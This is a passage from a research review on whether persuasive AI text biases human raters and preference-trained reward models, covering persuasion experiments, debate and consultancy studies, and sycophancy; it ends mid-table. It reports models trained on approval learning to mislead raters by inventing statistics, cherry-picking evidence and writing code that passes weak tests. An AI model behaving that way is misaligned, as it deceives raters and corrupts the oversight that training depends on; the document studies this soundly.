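The other estimate comes from the claim counts. In the expert experiments, the unconstrained AI made about six claims per reply and 37 in all, so the count doubled 2.7 times after the first reply. At 2.6 points per doubling, the later replies added about 7 of the 14 points, leaving about half the effect to the first reply. This calculation extends the doubling rule to fewer claims than either version of the AI made. Since the debaters did better with few claims than the rule predicts, the estimate may well understate the first reply's share.

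### Whether the gap grows with stronger models

Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that conversation could gain more from larger models than static messages do. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had people read single messages from 24 models of very different sizes. They concluded that returns to model size diminish sharply and that a ceiling is near. In the 2025 conversations, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

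These two findings are closer than they appear. A fixed gain for every tenfold increase is itself a steeply diminishing return, since each further gain takes ten times as much added scale as the last. The studies also use different units. The 2024 study found a gain of 1.26 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.3 such units, so it gives a gain of 1.26 × 2.3 = 2.9 points.

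Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. A model with ten times the parameters therefore takes ten times the computation if the text stays the same, and a hundred times if the text also grows tenfold. This puts the return for single messages between 1.5 and 2.9 points per tenfold increase in computation. The 1.59 points for conversations is near the bottom of that range.

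The case for a ceiling on single messages rests on the 2024 study, which scored each message on whether it was coherent, on topic and in favor of the right position. This score was the only feature that reliably predicted persuasion, while word count, readability and emotional language did not. Once the researchers adjusted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. Small models persuaded less because they often failed at the task, and the leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores. A model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, which is far larger.

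However, the study didn't count claims, and all its messages were about 150 to 250 words long. It therefore shows that a better model can't do much more with 200 words, but it didn't test what one could do with 800. Conversations don't have that limit. In conversation, the gain from model size was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for chat in the same way, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the strongest models showed no reliable gain from size in conversation either.

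Two comparisons from 2025 are the only direct evidence on the gap between conversation and a single message. Conversation led by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and by 3.60 with GPT-4.5, whose developer is thought to have used five or six times as much computation. The confidence interval for the 0.66-point difference runs from about −2 to 3.4 if we use the largest standard errors that fit the reported p-values. The gap may therefore be larger, smaller or the same with GPT-4.5.

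The expert experiments began in October 2025, five months after the earlier ones ended. In the first two, conversations with the unconstrained AI contained about 37 claims, compared with an average of 22 in the most persuasive conditions of the earlier experiments and fewer than six in the average condition. The effect was also larger, about 14 points compared with 10.6 for the earlier fact-giving instructions, though the issues and the control group were different. If newer models persuade more because they make more claims, conversation's advantage over messages limited to 200 words will grow.

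A response that a rater reads has no such limit. At the constrained AI's rate of one claim per 29 words, a response of 1,000 words would contain about 34 claims, nearly as many as a whole conversation with the unconstrained AI.

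## Carrying the result over to a person who rates one output

Applying the persuasion experiments to a rater takes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reading one AI response shifts people's opinions about its subject.
2. A rater has to read a response before she can rate it.
3. A response that shifts a rater's opinion gets a better rating from her as a result.
4. So a response can earn a better rating by persuading the rater.

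Many experiments show that one response can shift opinions, and a rater has to read a response to rate it properly. There is much less evidence that a changed opinion leads to a higher rating, and the conclusion depends on that step.

### Whether one reading is enough

In the British experiments, a 200-word message had about two thirds of a conversation's effect, and some longer texts matched or beat a conversation. Raters know that an AI wrote the text, but that probably does little to protect them from being persuaded. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about four policy proposals moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human as the author did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people judged the messages to be, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

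In nearly all of the experiments, researchers told the model to persuade, whereas a rater usually sees answers from a model with no such instruction. Ordinary answers can still lean to one side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions, based on Reddit posts, about 20 disputed American issues. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. The gap was widest for GPT 5.4, which scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also cites earlier work in which interacting with a language model changed political attitudes even though nobody intended to persuade. An ordinary answer probably shifts opinions less than a deliberately persuasive one, but there is no good reason to assume that it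 has no effect.

Raters could label responses without reading them. *RSI Arena* (2026), a test in which visitors compared anonymous answers from two models, checked for this by including some pairs with one off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of the 102 checks, so they read at least enough to see what each answer was about. Checks like this can't show how much of an argument a rater takes in, and a rater who skims will miss some of it.

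### Whether a changed opinion reaches the rating

Stray and colleagues' study also comes closest to testing this step. They recruited 7,434 Americans and asked each for a position on four of the 20 issues. For each issue, participants then read one AI response and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response." The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each response was either a model's default answer, one that GPT 5.4 had written to argue for one side, or a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

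A one-sided response averaged 0.74 to 0.75 among people whose side it took and 0.47 to 0.48 among people on the other side. The balanced response averaged 0.68 to 0.69 among both groups. Ruth's response A is one-sided, arguing for the insecticide ban, and response B is balanced, giving considerations for and against it. Based on these averages, a rater who supports the ban would favor A by about 0.06, and a rater who opposes it would favor B by about 0.21. If A changed Ruth's mind about the ban while she was reading, her choice could change too.

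However, the study compared people who already disagreed with each other. It asked for their positions only before they read, so it can't show whether a response changed anyone's mind and got a better rating as a result. A longtime supporter of gun control may approve of a response because it agrees with her. Someone the response has just persuaded may approve less because she still has doubts, or more because it taught her something. One participant who liked Gemini's answer about the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before," and the researchers list new perspectives among the common reasons for high ratings. Such comments show that persuasion and approval can go together, but not how often they do.

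Asking raters about quality instead of approval may not keep their opinions out of their ratings. People rated a response that took their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with an average difference of 2% or less. Their answers about approval, fairness, bias and several other qualities were also strongly correlated.

Researchers who study health campaigns have long asked people how effective a message seems, hoping to predict whether it will work. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found that these judgments correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Persuaded people may rate the message more highly, or people who think well of a message may be more easily persuaded by it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* compared the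 two explanations using data on messages that appeal to fear. Its first two data sets, with about 200 people each, fit the second explanation better.

If the judgment always came first, a changed opinion would not raise the rating, and the third premise would be false. But each of those data sets recorded judgments and attitudes at a single point in time, so the researchers had to infer the order from statistical patterns. The judgments were also about whether a message would work, not whether a response was accurate or helpful.

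Persuasive text could get better ratings even if the third premise were false, because the same features may both earn approval and change minds. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries to choose between four models' first replies to the same prompt. Each additional 100 characters in a reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of its being chosen. Of the four traits the researchers scored, specific content was the strongest predictor of people's later ratings, even after adjusting for length. Since factual claims are also associated with persuasion, a response full of them may both convince Ruth and strike her as thorough, in which case her label would favor persuasive text whether or not her new opinion affected it.

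A developer's options depend on the cause. If raters' opinions affect their ratings, the developer could ask for their views before and after reading and look for labels that follow the change. If the number of claims affects the ratings instead, asking for views wouldn't help much, and the developer would need to have the claims checked.

### How the rater's situation differs

The table compares typical participants in the large persuasion experiments with a rater who reads a pair of responses.

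| | Reader of a single message | Person in an AI conversation | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | Usually the researchers | Usually the researchers | The developer or a user, or the rater herself if she writes the prompt |
| Prior opinion | Researchers often measure it | Researchers often measure it | Unknown, and she may not have one |
| What the person reads | One text, usually about 200 words | Several replies, about 1,800 words in a typical 2026 conversation | Usually two responses side by side, with no standard length |
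| Time | About a minute for 200 words | 9 to 14 minutes in the largest studies | As long as she takes over the item |
| Aim of the text | To persuade | To persuade | To answer a request |
| What the person records | Her opinion on the issue | Her opinion on the issue | Which response is better, or a score |

When two responses disagree, seeing both protects a rater from one-sided persuasion. Ruth reads in response B what a ban would cost growers, which she might not have considered if she had read only A. If both responses argued for the ban, they would both raise her support for it but hardly affect her choice between them, because neither would gain an advantage. Persuasion therefore affects a comparison only through the difference in how persuasive the responses are. Someone who scores a single response has no second response to supply opposing arguments or offset the first one's effect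 on the score.

Raters are also told to judge the output, and someone looking for errors may be harder to persuade. But the instructions only help if she can find the errors. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers still often preferred responses with broken web links. The company had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

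Having no prior opinion could make a rater easier to influence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research which found that people often answer questions they have no settled view on, using whatever considerations come to mind. For a rater, many of those considerations will come from the response she has just read. Such judgments can also be unstable. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

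A rater with no settled view may also answer more randomly, which hides the effect of a persuasive response instead of adding to it. Having an opinion doesn't make people hard to persuade. In the 2025 British experiments, people who began by disagreeing with the AI changed their views more than average, partly because they had more room to change.

A technical subject is more clearly a risk, because the rater can't check the claims and has to judge by how the response sounds. Bai and colleagues found three cases in which their reward model was confidently wrong. Each time, it scored a thorough-sounding response with misleading information above one in which the assistant admitted not knowing the answer. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work, and the higher-scoring response gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead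 of 538. The researchers wrote these examples themselves, so they differed from the model-written responses used to train the reward model, which may explain the errors. But the reward model was also trained on the preferences of people who mostly weren't checking facts.

How long a changed opinion lasts matters only if the rater later labels other responses on the same subject. That can happen when a few people do most of the labeling. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data.

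### Raters who talk with the model

Some raters do have conversations, so the experiments on AI conversation apply to them more directly. In Anthropic's 2022 project, a worker wrote a message on any subject, read two replies, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply and included about four such comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to get the model to give harmful replies and chose the more harmful of each pair.

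By her fourth choice, a worker has read eight replies, and her three earlier choices have shaped the conversation. If she tends to choose replies that convince her, the conversation moves further in a direction she finds convincing. Selection for persuasion was stronger in the 2025 British experiments, where a reward model picked the most persuasive of 12 replies, while the worker picks the more helpful of two. But she has still heard one side's case several times by the time she gives her later labels.

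*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of AI replies on subjects much like those in persuasion experiments. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked them to spend a third of their conversations on controversial subjects and another third on things that mattered to them or reflected their values. At the first turn, participants rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its replies at each later turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a reply good, because they wanted people's own judgments.

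These conversations probably gave the models less opportunity to persuade people than the British experiments did. They averaged 3.4 turns, and the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. The constrained AI in the 2026 expert experiments made one claim per 29 words, and at that rate a 50-word reply would contain fewer than two claims.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) says she can vote at once or continue chatting until she can identify a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: "A is better," "B is better," "tie," and "both are bad." A vote may therefore reflect one pair of replies or a long exchange with both models. *RSI Arena*, which ran in October 2026, used almost the same procedure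 and also allowed follow-up questions. Of the 1,291 votes its organizers kept, 288 were ties or "both are bad."

PRISM-X collected judgments from the same people before and after a conversation. In September 2025, participants chose their favorite of four first replies, then talked with all four models for at least two minutes and ranked them. Two of the models were further trained on ratings from the original PRISM data. Their odds of being the favorite were 1.46 and 1.31 times those of the standard model after the first reply, and 1.7 and 1.6 times after the conversation. The four models ranked in the same order both times.

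One reply was therefore enough to show most of the difference between the models. In several experiments, one message also had most of the effect on opinion that a conversation had. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the PRISM-X figures measure which model people liked, not whether it changed their minds. People who had already picked a favorite may also have stuck with it.

### How a small push changes the labels

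A simple model shows how persuasion could affect the choice between two responses. Suppose the average rater, if neither response persuaded her, would favor A over B by an amount μ, which is negative if she would favor B. Raters' judgments vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. If A persuades raters and this adds δ to their judgment of A, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ + δ) / σ)

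Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If B is also persuasive, δ is the difference between the two persuasive effects.

Suppose B is slightly better, with μ = −0.2σ. The table gives A's share of the choices for different pushes, and the gap between the scores a reward model would give A and B under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Persuasive push (δ) | Raters who prefer A | Reward model's score for A minus its score for B |
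|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | −0.32 |
| 0.1σ | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0.2σ | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3σ | 54% | +0.16 |

With no push, the reward model learns that B is better, but with a push of 0.3σ it learns that A is better, and the developer's training then favors responses like A.

Collecting more labels makes this worse. Persuasion pushes raters in the same direction, so averaging their votes removes random errors but not the push, which becomes more likely to decide the result. If 101 independent raters vote on the pair, A wins a majority about 5% of the time with no push and about 79% of the time with a push of 0.3σ.

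The pushes in the table are assumptions, because no study has measured how many standard deviations a given shift in opinion moves a rating. Stray and colleagues' data allow a rough guess if we assume that a person who changes sides then rates like everyone else on her new side. Changing sides would raise her approval of a one-sided response by 0.27. The ratings had a standard deviation of around 0.3, judging by how many were very high or very low, so the difference between two unrelated ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Changing sides completely would then be a push of 0.27 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.64σ.

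Most people who read a message don't change sides. Chen and colleagues' chatbots raised the share of people who supported an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. If a response changed the same share of raters' minds, the average push would be 0.13 × 0.64σ, or about 0.08σ, and A's share would rise from 42% to 45%. A push of 0.2σ would require about 3 in 10 raters to change sides. On this guess, the larger pushes in the table are too high for a typical policy question. But σ could be smaller when one person compares two responses side by side, because a strict or generous rater tends to treat both the same way. With a smaller σ, the same shift in ratings would change A's share by more.

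Persuasion changes the most labels when raters are nearly evenly split. A 0.3σ push toward A raises A's share by 12 points if A and B are equally good, but by only 2 points if A is 2σ worse. Many real comparisons may be close calls. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the study secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps and often justified the response they had turned down. People who miss a swap may not have held their original preference firmly, though some may have noticed and said nothing.

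Wu also trained reward models on data in which some labels had been reversed. When 30% of the labels were reversed, the reward model learned almost nothing if the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, but it was damaged much less if they were on the clearest pairs. Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check, changed little when the damage was small. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed a random 10% of labels. The persuasive effect estimated above would reverse far fewer than 30% of labels, but its errors would all favor the same kind of text, so a reward model could learn a preference for that text.

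### The objection from petition signing

In petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026, effects on support for a petition barely predicted effects on signing it, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.18. This is a reason to doubt the argument, because rating a response is also an action, and effects on opinion may not predict which responses people rate highest.

The experiments also suggest that opinions and actions change for different reasons. Versions of the AI that people said they learned more from had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but the correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared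 with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

But these correlations compare versions of the AI, not people. The version that changes opinions most may not get the most signatures, but that doesn't mean persuasion leaves behavior unchanged. All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive AI were also 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation with the organization behind the petition when they could move it to another charity. In their June 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed professional fundraisers both at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money.

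Other research has found a closer match between attitudes and behavior. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes a meta-analysis by O'Keefe of studies that compared two messages. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behavior in 49 of 60 comparisons, or 82%. The paper's simulation suggests a correlation of at least 0.85 between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior. If the true correlation were 0.05 to 0.18, the two effects would favor the same message in 52% to 56% of comparisons. The correlations in the petition experiments are imprecise, and random error in each estimate also pulls them toward zero, so the experiments could have missed a real relationship.

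Effects on labels are also likely to look more like the effects on opinion than the effects on signing. Signing took extra steps on another website, and the AI mainly pushed existing supporters to take them. A rater needs no push because giving labels is her job, and a label is itself a judgment, like an opinion. Raters also reward what changed opinions in the petition experiments, which was information and the sense of having learned something.

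Even if a single message has two thirds of a conversation's effect on opinion, the objection still means that it could have a larger or smaller share of the conversation's effect on labels.

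## Evidence from people who judge AI outputs, and from training on human reactions

Nobody can mark an opinion about an insecticide ban as right or wrong, so persuasion experiments show whether people changed their minds, but not whether their new views were closer to the truth. Other researchers have asked people to judge arguments about questions that have a correct answer. This task is less like political persuasion but closer to rating AI outputs. If a rater's job is to say whether an answer is correct, she labels it according to her belief, so a text that changes the belief also changes the label. This removes the doubtful assumption that a changed opinion leads to a higher rating.

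### Judges who ask and judges who only read

These experiments grew out of a worry that people will have to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the judge depends on one source that may be arguing for a falsehood.

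The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judge chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers wrote a short argument for each answer and picked supporting quotes from the story. The 194 crowd workers who judged the answers had 90 seconds with the story. Those who also saw the quotes but not the arguments were right 72% to 74% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Those who saw both were right 68% to 72% of the time, so the arguments didn't help.

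The same team then added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, the best half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. The judges couldn't reply, so the experiment tested a second round of text, not interactivity.

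Michael and colleagues let the judges ask questions. Their 19 participants, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as judges and debaters in 413 sessions. Only the debaters had the story. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. With GPT-4 as the debater, they were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

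Every judge could ask questions, so the study can't show whether asking helped. But in 52% of the wrong judgments in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The researchers suggest that catching the AI in a clumsy lie told judges which side it was on.

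Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, directly compared judges who read a finished transcript with judges who could comment or ask questions after each round. Language models with access to the story argued for three rounds, and a tool marked the quotes that really came from the text. The 21 judges made 953 judgments in the test phase and were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

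Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters toward whatever she is unsure about. But if each version had about 200 judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 6 percentage points either way, so interactive debate could still have a modest benefit that the experiment didn't detect.

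Consultancy is closer to the situation of someone who reads one response, but the comparison there is less clean because people who read a static consultancy transcript still saw answers to questions that GPT-4-Turbo had asked. Debate beat static consultancy at p = 0.001 and interactive consultancy at p = 0.048. With about 200 judgments per version, those p-values correspond to leads of roughly 12 and 7 points, so judges who questioned the consultant themselves would have done about 5 points better than those who read GPT-4-Turbo's questions. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, though it is also plausible that asking questions matters most when nobody else is there to object to a one-sided case.

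Most of the benefit of a debate may come from reading a case for each answer, not from the two sides responding to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used language models as judges. On harder questions, they were right 56.7% of the time after one consultancy (a case for a single answer), 62.0% after two consultancies for opposite answers, and 65.7% after a debate. On easier questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%.

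### Newer experiments with judges

Researchers have since moved from fictional stories to questions on which people already have views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

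*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). The change after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant.

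The improvement after debate probably overstates how much debate helped. The group that read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat if people had simply answered again. Judging from the percentages, that group had only about 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%. Its final 9-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

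The same study includes a small test of interaction after reading. One group read a debate, answered, and then discussed the claim with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Individual accuracy was 54.3% before the discussion and 57.1% after it, a difference well within chance. Others discussed the debate with each other in groups of two to four, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who had already read both sides judged about equally well with and without a conversation.

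The result for consultancy is harder to interpret, because average accuracy can stay near 50% even if people changed their minds. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so if it persuaded people equally well either way, the changes would cancel out. A text can therefore be highly persuasive in an opinion study, which measures changes of mind, and appear to have no effect in a judge study, which measures accuracy.

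### Training a model on raters' approval

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged text from writers or models that had not learned from the reactions of similar judges. A model trained on preference labels does learn from what raters approve. Khan and colleagues produced a mild version of this by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and keeping the one that a language model rated most convincing. When the judges were language models, this selection made them more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, because it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

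In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models by reinforcement learning, one that answered QuALITY questions with a supporting argument and one that wrote computer programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

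The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about stories and 10 students to judge programs, and paid them more for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story. Students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run the code, but neither group could ask the model anything.

| What training rewarded | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
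|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that a Chatbot Arena reward model scored highly | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Answers that a QuALITY reward model scored highly | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, the last column includes only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

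With the Chatbot Arena reward model and with the programs, nearly all the new errors were wrong outputs that raters approved. With the QuALITY reward model, wrongly approved outputs rose by about 11 points and wrongly rejected ones by about 5, and raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. These breakdowns assume that correctness did not change. In that case, the change in approval equals the rise in wrongly approved outputs minus the rise in wrongly rejected ones, and the change in the error rate equals the sum of the two rises.

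Several checks support the result. Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Raters also tried as hard as before, since readers used their full three minutes either way and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more correct and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The small models they used could therefore improve at the task, and mostly learned to look right because the original reward was flawed.

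The trained model's wrong answers were convincing in ways that resemble those seen in the persuasion experiments. It invented authoritative-sounding statistics, picked out passages that supported the wrong answer, and argued consistently where the original model had contradicted itself. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests they wrote, which the programs passed.

The study's reach is limited. Its models had 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might earn approval more often by being right. Raters had only three minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, and might catch more errors with more time. The programming result comes from training on simple tests rather than human labels, although the tests agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The result closest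 to ordinary practice comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses to all sorts of prompts. Training on those votes made a model better at passing off wrong answers about stories as correct.

This is the most direct evidence on people who read one output. After the model was trained on approval, raters who could not ask questions approved more wrong answers, and their labels alone would have suggested that the model had improved. But the answers were about facts that raters could in principle look up, so this evidence doesn't show whether training on approval also makes a model better at changing opinions about a policy.

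### Selecting replies by how far they change minds

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick, from 12 or more candidates, the reply most likely to change the person's opinion.

This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points (p < 0.001). The models were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the researchers had trained only for general conversation. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

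Models with their developers' own post-training gained much less, an average of 0.63 points across two experiments. They gained nothing in the first (−0.08 points) and 0.80 points in the second, where the reward model chose from 20 replies. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are more uniform, which gives a reward model less to choose from. Developers may also have already trained these models to do much of what the reward model was selecting for, although the experiments can't show this.

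Selection also reduced the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points (p < 0.001), and the models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the 0.30 points of persuasion per claim estimated from the same experiments, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the reward model must have selected for other persuasive features too.

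The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but made no significant difference to persuasion (+0.26 points). The gain in persuasion came instead from predicting people's reactions and choosing replies accordingly.

The procedure resembles preference training. In both, researchers collect people's reactions to AI text, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to choose what other people will read. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on some people's reactions can help predict what will persuade others.

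However, this reward model learned from changes in opinion, not from preferences. Preference training would favor a reply that pleases the reader without changing her opinion over one that changes her opinion but annoys her.

The reward model scored each reply using everything the person had said so far, so it could favor replies that dealt with their particular objections. A rater's label on a single response contains no such information. The candidate replies were also all attempts at persuasion, whereas an ordinary assistant's responses vary in many other ways that raters reward.

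The strength of the selection also differs. If the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, while the better of two, which is what a rater picks, is 0.56 above it. A real reward model ranks imperfectly, so its gain would be smaller. But reinforcement learning can produce a much larger shift than picking from 12 candidates, because it changes the model over many rounds of training.

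Developers' ordinary post-training can affect persuasion and accuracy even more than this selection did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Training on raters' approval could produce such a pattern, but the cause is unknown because the researchers could not see how OpenAI had trained either version.

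### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels reduces random errors but not a push that all raters share, and a short calculation shows how quickly the shared part takes over. Suppose each rater's score for a response is its true quality, plus a bias b that all raters share, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The error in the average of n scores is then

error in the average = b + a random error of typical size σ/√n

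Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, each rater's random error is 20 points, and all raters share a bias of 2 points. With one rater, the random error hides the bias. Averaging 100 raters reduces the random error to 2 points, the same size as the bias. Averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2 points, but the bias is still 2 points and makes up nearly all the remaining error.

Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment had a real bias of this kind. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every 10 extra words in the argument for it, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. An extra 30 words would add about 3.6 points. If 100 people each chose between a long and a short argument, chance would typically move the result by 5 points, which could hide the bias. With 10,000 choices, chance would typically move it by half a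 point.

A reward model learns under the second condition even if only one person labels each pair of responses. It pools thousands of labels on different pairs, so it can pick up anything that raters consistently reward, such as length or a confident tone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this process for a model's tendency to agree with the user, and gives conditions under which preference data biases the reward and the biased reward then changes the model's behavior.

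In Wen and colleagues' study, training with the QuALITY reward model raised the chance that a rater approved a wrong answer from 41.0% to 65.1%. If that chance is the same for every wrong answer and raters judge independently, a majority of three raters would approve a wrong answer 37% of the time before training and 72% after. With 101 raters, the figures would be 3% and more than 99%. Adding raters makes the majority more accurate when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when the text misleads most of them.

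Wrong answers surely differ in how convincing they are, so these figures are too extreme. If 65% of the wrong answers fooled every rater and the rest fooled none, the majority would approve 65% of them no matter how many raters voted.

Some apparently random disagreement between raters also pushes ratings in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

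Using different kinds of raters can help if their biases also differ. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges, panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate after discussing a debate, falling from 50.9% to 48.1% (not significant). Panels of seven drawn from different models improved after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Human raters with opposing politics could similarly offset each other's leanings on the insecticide ban, but not a preference that nearly all of them share, such as the one for longer arguments.

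## How to test the question directly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closest to measuring persuasion and rating in the same people. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read one AI reply that either took their side or disapproved. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how good the AI's response was.

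| Experiment | How much more right people felt if the AI took their side | How much higher they rated the response | Rating shift per step of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, first experiment | 2.07 steps | 0.64 steps | 0.31 |
| One reply, second experiment | 1.55 steps | 0.90 steps | 0.58 |
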